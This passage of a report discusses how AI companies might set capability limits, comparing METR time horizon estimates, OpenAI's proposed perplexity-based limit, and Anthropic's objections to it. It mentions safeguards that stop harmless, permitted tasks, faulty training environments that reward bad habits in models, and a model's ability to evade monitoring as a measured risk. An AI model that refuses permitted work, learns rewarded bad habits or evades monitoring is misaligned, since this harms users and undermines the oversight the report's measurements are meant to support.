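The LessWrong proposal would cap time horizon at two months. Time horizon measures ability more directly than compute does, but the estimates are rough. In January 2026, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous set of tasks. At the current doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress.

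The longest tasks cause much of the difficulty. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26. The trend also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

A long time horizon can also be a false alarm, since most of the tasks used to measure it have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that required judgment. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

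The opposite error is more likely in biology. A novice who keeps failing at one laboratory step may need only a few short, accurate answers, so a model with a modest time horizon could give dangerous help.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that companies can take before a model's training is complete. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, argued that developers should use *perplexity* to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and

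perplexity = exp(loss)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's loss figures, measured on internal code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

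Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Measuring loss doesn't require waiting for a trend or eliciting the model's best performance, because loss is calculated directly from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed text. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called perplexity, which is derived from loss, a natural metric for setting such limits.

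Pretraining loss would have been a poor measure of OpenAI's recent progress, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress between them came after pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would not have stopped GPT-5.2.

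#### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss curve on December 4. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. His figures for four OpenAI models appear in another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), and in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

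| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic measured before its recent speed-up, but the loss barely reflected it.

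Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training in ways that make the loss worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so the model's perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

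The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model can learn bad habits if a faulty training environment rewards them. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, and the 95% interval for the capped pace runs from about a third to three-quarters of the current pace.

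Ivanov doubts that the result would fully apply to the leading companies. If a cap made them move money and researchers to later stages of training, progress at a fixed perplexity could be faster than in the past. It could also be slower, because some of the open models' gains may have come from copying stronger closed models, and a cap would hold those back too. Halving the speed of progress would still be useful if the companies used the extra time to improve their monitoring.

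Each company also measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way, so the numbers can't be compared between companies. OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. A common test could solve part of this problem, but someone outside the companies would have to run it. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays don't propose any outside check, while Kaplan's mentions evaluators who would work inside the companies.

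Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would catch more of the danger, but it would bring back the slow and disputed measurements that people hoped to avoid by using perplexity.

### The case against constant precaution

Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, which is a reason to use thresholds instead of applying the strongest safeguards to every model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones and some unrelated to cybersecurity. The restrictions also affected defenders, because at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. If a false alarm stops someone from fixing a software flaw, the flaw could stay open for longer.

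A rule based on doubt also has no natural end, whereas a woman can stop contraception after a year without a period, and at 55 in any case. Once AI models pass nearly all the quick tests, the company can't rule out danger in any new model, so every model gets the same verdict. The company then needs harder tests or slower studies to decide when it could safely relax its precautions.

Anthropic's main complaint, written in February 2026, was that its doubts made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It had hoped that when it reached a threshold, its evidence would help convince other companies and governments to act too. This matters most at higher levels of capability. Anthropic could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards by itself, but it doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One example was protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which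 a RAND report describes as not currently possible and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that in February Anthropic gave up an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead. OpenAI's pauses in August were short and partial, so they test this argument only slightly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted at the time that neither company was stopping.

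The argument is strongest against a long halt by a single company. It is much weaker against filters, monitoring or a delay of a few weeks, which do little to change who is ahead. A company would need others to join a longer halt, and they are more likely to join if they can see proof. In August OpenAI could tell them only that it had doubts about Astra, but by September it had working exploits to show them.
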